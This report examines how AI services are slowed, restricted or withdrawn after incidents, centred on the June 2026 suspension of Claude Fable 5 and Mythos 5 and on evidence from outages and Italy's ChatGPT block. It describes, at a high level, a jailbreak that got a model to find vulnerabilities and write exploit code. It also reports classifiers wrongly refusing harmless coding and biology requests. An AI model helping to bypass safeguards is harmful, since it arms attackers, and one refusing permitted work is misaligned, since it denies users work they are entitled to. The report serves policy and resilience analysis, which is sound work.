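# Slowing or pausing AI services after a serious incident

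## What it means to throttle an AI service

Throttling an AI service means deliberately reducing the use of a service that people already rely on, by restricting its speed, who can use it or what it can do, or by switching it off altogether. Providers impose limits every day for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of machines. After a serious incident, in which the service causes or contributes to grave harm, the purpose is to stop the harm. The provider may choose to act, or a government may order it to. Either way, users still have work to do, and what they do instead strongly affects how much the measure costs and how much harm it prevents. Substitutability is how far, how fast and at what cost they can get the same work done another way.

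### From the model to the user

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. In a hosted service, users never receive the file. The provider, the company that supplies the model or service, keeps the weights on servers with many accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. When a user sends a request, the servers run the model to compute an answer and send it back. This computation, called inference, is done anew for every request.

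Because every request has to reach the provider's servers, the provider can refuse some or all requests at any time. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control because anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) left open models out of *Deployment corrections*, an early plan for responding to incidents with advanced models, for this reason and called restrictions on them largely unenforceable.

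Requests reach an AI model by several routes. Some people use the provider's own app, while others use another company's product, which sends their requests on through a programming interface. An organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or work is a deployer, and its customers may not know whose model they are using. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and knowledge about its own business. Each organisation may see only part of this chain.

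The full chain is much longer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced it from chip makers and cloud companies to application builders and consumers. The search started with 36 model providers and gathered over 13,000 public documents, which showed relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The map omits private deals. A provider about to switch something off can look up its direct customers, but it may well not know who depends on them.

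Cloud companies complicate throttling further because they sometimes run the model themselves. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Anthropic's Claude models in two ways. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the first, in which Anthropic runs the inference and AWS handles login and billing. In the second, Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs everything. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, Bedrock copies the model provider's software into accounts that AWS owns and the provider cannot enter. Anthropic could therefore cut off the first service without AWS's help, but would presumably need that help to cut off the second.

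The two services draw on separate pools of computing capacity, and Anthropic tells customers that they can "fail over" between them, which means switching to one when the other breaks. This helps when one host breaks down, but not when the model itself is at fault. If a stop covered only one service, failing over would let customers keep using the faulty model on the other.

### Slowing a rollout, restricting a service, withdrawing a model, shutting down a provider

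Slowing a rollout keeps a new model from reaching everyone at once. In mid-2026, for instance, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Users wait longer for the new model, but few lose a tool they have already organised their work around.

A provider can restrict a running service by capping the number of requests per hour, blocking a subject or suspending certain accounts, while everything else continues. In one hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company discovers that automated agents built on its model are running a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The company brings back an hourly cap on prompts, but exempts safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, that it had listed beforehand.

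Withdrawing a model leaves the provider's other models running. When a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that all its other models would stay available. A customer in that position keeps the same account, contract and software connection, and can send its requests to an older model if it accepts somewhat worse answers.

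Shutting down a provider also removes its older models. Every user then needs a different company, with a new contract, a new security review and new connections, and instructions tuned for one model may work less well on another. The US Department of Defense's ban on Anthropic's technology in early 2026 is a partial example, because it covered a whole provider but only for one class of users. Retail Gazette's *The US govt has labelled Anthropic a ‘supply chain risk’* (2026) reported the government's label and the company's lawsuits challenging it.

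Firms can easily underestimate the effect of losing an AI provider. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on how financial firms keep services going through disruption, describes a firm that uses one provider's model in its customer-service assistant, in several internal tools and to check new customers' documents. The firm might be able to tolerate losing any one of these uses but not all of them at once. A review that assesses each use separately will miss this risk.

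The two measures also differ in how much computing hardware remains available. After a model withdrawal, the provider still has the accelerators that ran the model and can load another model onto them, though not instantly. After a provider shutdown, those accelerators may sit idle while the displaced users move to competitors' machines. A provider shutdown therefore strains the rest of the market much more than a model withdrawal that displaces the same number of users.

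### Harm that no single case reveals

In some incidents, called distributed harm, the harm is spread so thinly over users or places that no single case shows its size. Suppose a provider updates the model behind a popular chatbot, and the new version gives dangerous medical advice in one session in a million. At 100 million sessions a day, about 100 people receive dangerous advice each day, or some 3,000 in a month. A doctor who treats one of them sees only that case, and the patient may never mention the chatbot.

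Testing before release would probably have missed the fault. A tester who runs 10,000 trial conversations has about a 1% chance of encountering it. A 95% chance would require about three million conversations, and the tester would also have to recognise the bad answer.

The usual alarms would not go off either, because operators mostly watch for outages. Shelby describes a service in this condition as "continuously available and continuously wrong". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, concludes that courts and agencies can stop a system once its harm is visible, but are much weaker at interrupting small harms before they add up. Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Somebody had to notice and report those incidents, so they probably include few thinly spread harms.

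### What can be stored and what cannot

Customers cannot stockpile AI inference as a country stockpiles oil, because the computing happens when the request arrives. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) calls inference capacity perishable because nobody can sell an unused accelerator-hour later. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of inference prices, notes that customers can neither store nor resell tokens, the small units of text by which providers measure and charge for use. A hospital with allowance to spare cannot pass it to one that has just lost its supplier. Prepaid credit does not help, since it is only a claim on future computing and customers cannot use it while the service is off. A stock of checked answers may help somewhat with recurring questions, but it will not cover new ones.

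People can hold in reserve the things that produce inference or replace it. A provider can keep the weights of an older model and spare accelerators to run them on. A deployer can sign a contract with a second supplier or keep people who know how to do the work by hand. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank has an AI assistant for customers' first questions and a staffed contact centre able to take over all of them. The danger is that after the assistant has worked well for two years, somebody cuts the contact centre to save money.

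*Spot Markets for AI Inference* explains that providers size their fleets for the busiest hour, plus a margin for error, because loading weights onto a machine takes too long to meet a sudden surge. They can therefore take on considerable extra load immediately at quiet hours, but little more than the margin at the busiest hour. They can also postpone work that can wait, such as a batch of documents due by the end of the week, to free machines for users who need an answer now. How well a market absorbs displaced users thus depends partly on the time of day when a service is slowed or paused.

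### Why good substitutes help and hurt

A provider or regulator can stop an AI service on fairly weak evidence if users can move to something nearly as good within the hour, because a mistaken stop would do little harm. They will want stronger evidence when users have no alternative, because the stop itself would then do harm.

But the alternative may carry the same danger. Suppose the medical chatbot was giving 100 dangerous answers a day, and when the provider withdraws it, 80% of its sessions move to a replacement. If the replacement has the same fault at the same rate, it will give 80 dangerous answers a day. If it goes wrong a tenth as often, it will give 8. In general, the remaining harm is the original harm multiplied by the share of use that moves and by the replacement's risk relative to the original. Leakage is the movement of restricted use to a service with the same or a similar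 risk.

The replacement service could well share the fault, because two chatbots from different companies may both be built on the updated model. Ten services may run on only two or three models. A common-cause failure is one in which several services fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Shelby compares an industry that builds on a few models to a monoculture, a single crop that one disease can destroy.

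Whether a substitute model is safer depends on the kind of danger. If an update introduced a fault, the previous version is a good substitute because it does nearly the same work without the fault. If the danger is a skill, such as finding weaknesses in software, a substitute good enough for the skill's legitimate users may be good enough for attackers too. This was part of the dispute over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested, including some from rivals and some that were older and weaker, could reproduce the one working attack in the complaint. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, withdrawing the model did little to prevent people from obtaining that particular attack. Most users of a general-purpose model do not need its most dangerous skill, so a substitute without it would serve them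 well.

### Who can act

No one party controls the whole chain from training to use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, stresses that the developer who trains a model is often not the organisation that serves it, and that neither of them is the user. Perez concludes that halting an activity at one point may leave it running at another.

| Who acts | What it can stop | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
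| Provider | Its own apps, programming interface and servers | Copies on a cloud company's machines, until that company cooperates |
| Cloud host | The copies it runs and the machines it rents out | The same model on the provider's own servers or at another host |
| Deployer | The AI function in its own product | Every other product built on the same model |
| Regulator | Whatever its legal powers reach | Services outside its powers or its territory |
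| Court | The conduct of the parties before it | Everyone else's services, and the disputed one until the court rules |

The provider can usually act fastest, but it also has the most to lose, since customers whose applications break may leave for a competitor. A deployer knows its own users best. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it presents certain risks, although Perez notes that the Act does not specify who may order the suspension or when operation may resume. Perez finds that no US law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. This helps explain why the US government used export controls in June 2026.

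In the incidents that Perez studied, there was usually no technical means to stop a system that acted physically or on its own. When the harm came through information, as with the medical chatbot, there was usually some practical way to stop it, but nobody had clear authority to do so.

Much of the work has to happen before an incident. Someone has to assess how replaceable the service is, and providers and deployers have to set up reserves and line up other suppliers. After an incident, a person with authority must decide whether to stop the service, find the legal power to do so, and choose a measure that fits the danger. Other companies or countries that offer services with the same danger have to act too. The provider can then restore the service to a growing share of its users, with a check before each increase.

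## One withdrawal from start to finish: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every user of its newest model, Claude Fable 5, within hours of an order from the US government, and restored access less than three weeks later. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account of the dispute, describes this as the first time a government intervention led a company to suspend general access to an AI model. The suspension was a precaution, since nobody had publicly shown that Fable 5 had harmed anyone.

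### Three days on the market

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable 5 went on general sale. According to Anthropic, smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored each exchange with Fable 5 and blocked requests that looked like help with hacking. The company deliberately set them to block any request that did not look clearly safe, including many that were harmless.

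Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a launch-day review by a firm that tests AI models, describes a fallback that could pass flagged requests to an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, so a blocked request could still get an answer. In further results, the firm counted such fallbacks on 9% of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Opus 4.8 cost half as much per token and ranked just below Fable 5 in one of the firm's comparisons. Users therefore had a fairly close substitute on the same account from the first day, and some of their answers already came from it.

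Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that US officials tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, citing a person close to Anthropic who spoke to Reuters. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that other companies also warned the government that users could bypass the safeguards.

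Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration also asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, resisted. Bove does not date those requests. If they came before the order, the government issued it after failing to get a voluntary withdrawal.

### An order for some users, a stop for all

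The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Lutnick told the company to suspend exports of both models to every destination and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Dawn reported that Anthropic would need a licence for any such export and faced criminal and civil penalties for exporting without one. Export-control experts questioned whether the law covers a model that customers use only remotely.

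US citizens could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A provider with verified records for at least its business customers might have kept part of the service running, although a company with foreign engineers would still have had to block their access to the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need such nationality checks.

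Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, recorded when access ended. A script on Willison's computer sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. It received its last reply at about 9:58 pm Eastern time and its first error a minute later, a little more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. NDTV reported that Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. That is hard to reconcile with this log unless the 90 minutes began later in the evening. Access may also have ended at different times for different customers. Companies that used the model had only a Friday evening to prepare.

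Willison received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's system did not send his request there. A program that requested Fable 5 by name would keep failing until somebody changed the name or the program's own fallback took over. One person can change the name in seconds, but a company that has put it into dozens of internal tools has to find them all first.

Anthropic could perhaps have used its existing fallback to pass every request to Opus 4.8. That would have kept more programs running, but customers would have received answers from a model they had not chosen and might not have tested for the job. A customer-service tool can probably run this way for a weekend, but a tool that checks legal documents may be safer if it stops.

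### Whether the danger was special to Fable 5

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

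Anthropic's main objection was that other models could reproduce the exploit. It later tested eight, and all of them did, even Claude Haiku 4.5. Several also found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which a US order to Anthropic could not keep from Chinese military intelligence.

Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It believes that no provider can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps like this one. It argued that if one such gap justified recalling a model, providers could hardly release new models.

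These arguments are reasonably strong for the incident in Amazon's report, but they do not fully answer the government's worry. Testing whether other models can match one result does not show the worst result somebody could get from Fable 5 with the same technique or a better one. On that point, Anthropic cited thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, outside firms and the US and UK governments. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

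The objection is much weaker for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes that model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Because it had fewer safeguards, a hostile intelligence service that gained access through a careless partner might not have needed a jailbreak. Semafor reported that US officials were concerned about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The case for stopping Mythos 5 therefore looks stronger than the case for stopping Fable 5, although the government has published little of its evidence.

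Few people in government may have had the chance to weigh that evidence before the order went out. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the rules did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping the review presumably saved time, but it also removed an obvious opportunity to run the comparison with weaker models before millions of people lost access.

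The benefit of the stop is also almost impossible to measure, because there was no known harm to count. After a fault like the dangerous medical advice in the earlier example, a provider could compare the number of bad answers before and after a withdrawal. Here, even if no attack followed the withdrawal, one may have been unlikely anyway.

### What customers lost

Security teams had the clearest complaint. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that many companies were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). They wanted to fix weaknesses before attackers had similarly strong tools, and the suspension left them less time to do so. An older model was a poor replacement because they needed the skill in which Mythos was strongest.

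Gloster also warned that a blunt restriction could split teams that include foreign engineers and push people towards less visible workarounds. By Sunday, two days after the order, more than a hundred executives from cybersecurity and technology companies had signed a letter asking the government to lift it. Some worked at Google, which competes with Anthropic. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

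Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, told NDTV that teams had lost access to the models overnight, with no warning or recourse, because of one foreign government's decision. Chandrakant Agrawal of the Indian firm AppSquadz said that such a restriction could disrupt whole business processes. But none of the executives in NDTV's report estimated how much work had been lost or named a process that had stopped.

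The damage was probably modest for most Fable 5 customers. The model had been on sale for only three days, too short for many companies to have rebuilt important work around it, and the older models they had used the week before were still available. The research firm Forrester reached a similar judgement, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, an article about the withdrawal's effect on the market. If the government had instead ordered Anthropic to withdraw Opus 4.8 after months of use, many more companies would have had to retest their tools, and the obvious replacement might have been a competitor's model.

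The political effect may last longer than the practical one. Sobhan reported that European lawmakers described Washington's ability to shut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to build up its own AI. Companies outside the United States now have a reason to keep a second supplier, even if the June outage did them little harm.

### The return, in stages

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials in Washington on Monday 15 June, and the two sides were in contact almost every day. Lutnick first eased the controls on Friday 26 June, in a letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions on an attached list. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Everyone else remained under the controls, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Lutnick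 did not mention Fable 5 in the letter.

The version with fewer safeguards thus came back before the one with more. This order makes more sense if the government's main concern was who would get the model, because officials can examine a hundred named institutions but not the general public. Approving whole organisations also avoided the problem that had caused the complete shutdown, since Anthropic no longer had to establish the nationality of each person at an approved institution.

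On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan reported that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and to the large cloud companies' platforms soon afterwards.

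The main change to Fable 5 itself was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both extraordinarily strong. That judgment of the old safeguards fits poorly with the government's decision to stop the model.

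The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Flagged requests had gone to Opus 4.8 since launch, but users now saw this happen more often. A programmer might pay for Fable 5 and get the older model on a routine task. Within days, some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic said it would try to separate misuse from legitimate work more accurately.

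Other complaints had little to do with the order. Subscribers could at first use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and Anthropic planned to charge separately for the model after 7 July, later changed to 12 July. At least some of these limits would have come without the order, although *Quantitative Analysis* lists them among the conditions of the model's return. Artificial Analysis had noted on launch day that Anthropic intended to charge subscribers separately from 23 June, until it had enough computing capacity to include the model in their plans again.

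Anthropic's remaining promises mostly concern future models. It will give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. In effect, the government used the dispute to gain more influence over future model releases.

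### Where the usage went

No public dataset follows individual customers from Fable 5 to whatever they used next. The most detailed indirect evidence comes from OpenRouter, a gateway that lets developers reach hundreds of models from different companies through one connection. *State of AI* (2026), a broader study of AI use, also drew on OpenRouter's records. These records cover only requests sent through the gateway, so they exclude anyone who uses Anthropic's app or connects to the company directly.

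*Quantitative Analysis* used OpenRouter's daily figures to compare companies' shares of traffic in June. It reported that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of the withdrawal. Over the same period, the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. The article concluded that GLM had taken most of the share Anthropic lost.

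The zero is wrong, since the article's own daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. The weekly shares seem to count only its successor, GLM-5.2. The last column below corrects for this by adding up the daily traffic of both models. Anthropic's traffic is its share multiplied by the total.

| Week in June | All OpenRouter traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) | GLM's share as published | GLM's share, both models |
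|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% | about 2% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% | about 1% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% | about 8% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% | about 7% |

Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% between the week of the release and the end of the month, and it was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before the release. Its share fell further because total traffic grew. If Anthropic had held its 20.7% share without the ban, it would have handled about 1 trillion more tokens in the final week. GLM gained about 1.9 trillion over the same period, so even if all of Anthropic's lost tokens had gone to GLM, they would account for only about half of its growth.

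The timing also suggests that GLM's traffic rose because of GLM-5.2's own launch. Fable 5 became unavailable on Friday night, but GLM's traffic was below its usual level on Saturday, Sunday and Monday. It rose from 50 billion tokens on Monday to 262 billion on Tuesday 16 June, the day Z.ai announced the new model. GLM-5.2 cost roughly a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), and would have attracted developers even if Fable 5 had still been available. Some developers may have tried it because Fable 5 was unavailable, but the traffic figures don't separate them from those who came for the price.

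OpenRouter's users are also unusual. OpenAI accounted for less than 5% of the gateway's traffic in June, but 39.5% of US businesses paid OpenAI that month, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), which uses the spending records of Ramp's corporate customers. Shares differ even between gateways. On Vercel's, Google had 24% of June's tokens, about three times its share on OpenRouter, and Anthropic was the largest supplier.

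Only 5.8% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data used platforms of this kind, and their median spending on AI per employee was about 23 times that of the typical AI-buying business. Of these firms, 93.2% also paid Anthropic. These firms can switch models more easily than most, so other businesses would probably switch more slowly.

Ramp found no sign that businesses in general abandoned Anthropic. The share of US businesses paying the company rose 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%. This is better evidence than OpenRouter's on whether customers left for good, but it doesn't show temporary switching, because a company that sent half its work to OpenAI for two weeks and kept its Anthropic subscription would still count as an Anthropic customer.

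Spending data from Slash, another business payments company, weakly suggest temporary switching. Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026) looked at software companies and startups that spent significant amounts on OpenAI or Anthropic. The proportion paying both rose from 9% in May to 23% in June. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) found that this proportion fell to 15.4% in July, while Anthropic's share of all identified AI-platform spending rose from 47.6% to 67.9%.

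That is roughly what one would expect if customers added a second supplier during the withdrawal and some dropped it afterwards. But customers had begun moving towards using both companies in May, before Fable 5 came out. The figures are also volatile. Slash put Anthropic's share at about 55% for the 30 days to 24 June and at less than 48% for June as a whole, although the two periods largely overlap. A few large bills could produce much of the apparent swing.

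The withdrawal is hard to find in these figures, perhaps because Fable 5 accounted for little of what businesses bought from Anthropic. In its first month back, it made up only 6% of the tokens they bought from the company and 11.4% of their spending on its models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of that spending in July, in the breakdown that Willison reproduced. The high price probably held Fable 5 back, and the stricter classifier or the memory of the shutdown may have put some buyers off. Still, if its share was similarly small in June, most of Anthropic's business customers could have carried on with the models they were already using.

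## Measuring how replaceable a service is

Most customers probably coped easily with the loss of Fable 5. A provider or regulator would like to know in advance whether users could cope as easily the next time a service is stopped.

How replaceable an AI service is depends on how it is used. A customer who drafts emails with a model can replace it in minutes, but one who uses it to sort emergency patients cannot. A useful measure is therefore the share of a particular group of users who could do a particular task to an acceptable standard within a set time of losing the service, such as an hour, a day or a month.

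### Five things to measure

A substitute has to do the task well enough. The direct test is to run several hundred real requests through both the current service and the substitute, and have experts in the task grade the answers without knowing which system produced them. The share of answers that meet the required standard matters more than the average grade, because a tool that translates 95% of medical letters perfectly and reverses the meaning of the rest would still have an excellent average.

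Public benchmarks are a poor guide to how easily one service can replace another. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark, against 60.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode. Gemini's input price was also less than half of Claude's. Yet Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that Claude was still the most popular model in two large coding apps. Claude's lead is partly explained by Gemini having been out for only a few weeks. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have had qualities the benchmarks missed, or that coding tools may have worked better with it.

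Switching time runs from when the service stops until the replacement is doing acceptable work. An organisation can measure it in a drill by blocking the model on an ordinary working day and timing the recovery. Switching cost is mostly the staff time needed to reconnect the software, rewrite the instructions and test the results.

Contracts and data rules can delay a technically simple switch to another supplier. A hospital may need a signed agreement before it sends a new supplier any patient records, and a bank may need to finish a security review. The useful measure is the number of alternative suppliers that have already completed these steps. Some users are also attached to a particular model and will not accept another, even if it does better on every test.

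Averaging the five measures into one score would hide the obstacle that keeps a user from switching. If a replacement is just as good and takes an hour to connect, but the contract takes six weeks, the user still can't switch for six weeks.

### What usage records reveal

Economists measure substitution with a diversion ratio, the share of a product's lost use that goes to one rival. Suppose a provider withdraws a model that handled 100 million requests a day, and a competitor gains 30 million of them. The diversion ratio to that competitor is 30%. The other 70 million requests go elsewhere or are no longer made.

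Withdrawals are rare, so researchers mostly study launches. Fradkin collected daily figures for 249 models on the OpenRouter gateway between January and April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but use of competitors such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek showed no obvious change. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that replaced this preliminary one, found that the older Claude lost almost exactly as much use as the newer one gained. Launches of Google's cheap Flash models took little visible use from other models and seem to have attracted new use.

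If the same holds for withdrawals, customers who lose one Claude model will mostly want another Claude model. That helps when the fault lies in a single model, but not when the whole provider has to stop. However, the launch studies probably understate how well rivals could replace a withdrawn service, because they show where people go when they can keep what they have. Someone who would never leave Claude by choice might settle for GPT if they had to.

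Many firms have used more than one model. In Microsoft's records of business customers on its Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms sent over 90% of their usage to one model, which looks more like experimenting than maintaining a backup. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure during that period, so a firm with two models often had both from the same company and would have lost both if that company had shut down its service.

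The choice of models for a particular task can be much narrower than the market as a whole. Demirer and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. Many categories of use on OpenRouter, including programming and health, scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored nearly 8,000. *State of AI* found that Anthropic took more than 60% of spending in the programming category for most of the period it covered.

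Users in a concentrated market may still be able to switch, because the index measures only which models people chose. Translation had the highest concentration, but its users also chose the least capable models of any category, so many other models could presumably do the work.

Some users also stay with old models after better ones arrive. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, found old and new versions in use side by side. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* calls this surprising, because OpenRouter makes swapping models very easy. It suggests that testing a new model may be expensive, that customers may have built their applications around the old one, or that the models really do differ. A customer can pay for testing before an incident, but preparation can't make the replacement equal if the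 models really differ.

Even two hosts of the same open-weight model may not be perfect substitutes. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when one host raises its price by 10% relative to the others, its traffic falls by only about 11%. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, far more would leave. Some of this reflects OpenRouter's automatic routing, but hosts differ in speed and reliability, and may limit how much text the model can read at once.

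### When ChatGPT goes down

Outages come closer to a real stop because users lose the service without choosing to leave. Singapore Management University reports that its Professor Lin and colleagues found that share trading fell by roughly 10% relative to its average level during ChatGPT outages, and by more for companies that had just released news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) examined private investors' trading in five-minute intervals and found 5.6% less volume and 6.3% fewer trades during outages. The result held after excluding outages shorter than 30 minutes and days with company news, and a placebo test found no effect.

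These investors could have used another chatbot, but apparently many didn't, which makes sense if they expected ChatGPT back within the hour. Outages are therefore evidence about the first hours of a stop, and they probably overstate the lasting loss, since people have more reason to switch when they don't know when the service will return. Postponing a trade may also have harmed no one.

Providers could learn more from their own logs. If a customer's traffic jumps above its usual level after an outage, the customer probably saved up the work until service returned. If traffic only returns to normal, the customer either dropped the work or did it some other way, and the provider would have to ask which.

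### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April after OpenAI responded to them. Economists used public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries who still had the service.

In the earliest result, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Output here means releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to install. Releases are rare, and the share of users publishing one on a given day fell from about 2.4% to about 1.2%. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader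 measures of their activity did not change significantly.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample and found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output. However, programmers' daily chance of closing an issue (a logged bug or request) fell by about a third, from a low base. Less experienced users became more productive, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they struggled to correct.

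In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed developers for much longer and found that productivity fell by 6.4% during the block. The fall was largest among less experienced developers. Developers also took up new programming languages 8.4% less.

| Study | Programmers | Period | Effect of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | First two working days | Releases down about 50% |
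| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant overall change; less experienced users produced more |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Productivity down 6.4%, and by more among less experienced developers |

The two newer studies disagree about novices, perhaps because they cover periods of different lengths. In the first few days without the AI service, a beginner may benefit from not having to deal with bad suggestions, but over a month the same person may get stuck more often without its help. The studies also define experience and output differently. The longer study seems the better guide to a stop that might last weeks.

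Some Italians got around the block. On the first working day, Google's index of search interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 52.2 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated it would have been without the block. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Searching for a VPN isn't the same as using one, but the pattern suggests that many people looked for a way in and found it. If a provider switched a model off everywhere, a VPN wouldn't restore access, so users might lose more than the Italians did.

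The Italian figures also date from 2023, when programmers mostly typed questions into a chat window. GitHub Copilot, a separate coding assistant, kept working during the block. *State of AI* found that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in early 2025 to more than half by the end of that year, much of it from agents that carry out several steps on their own. A similar block today would interrupt more work, although programmers would have more alternatives.

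Investors may have expected the block to do more harm than programmers experienced. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than those of less exposed firms. That gap is too large to be the cost of one month without a chatbot, so investors more likely feared that the block would last or that stricter rules would follow.

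### Working with no model at all

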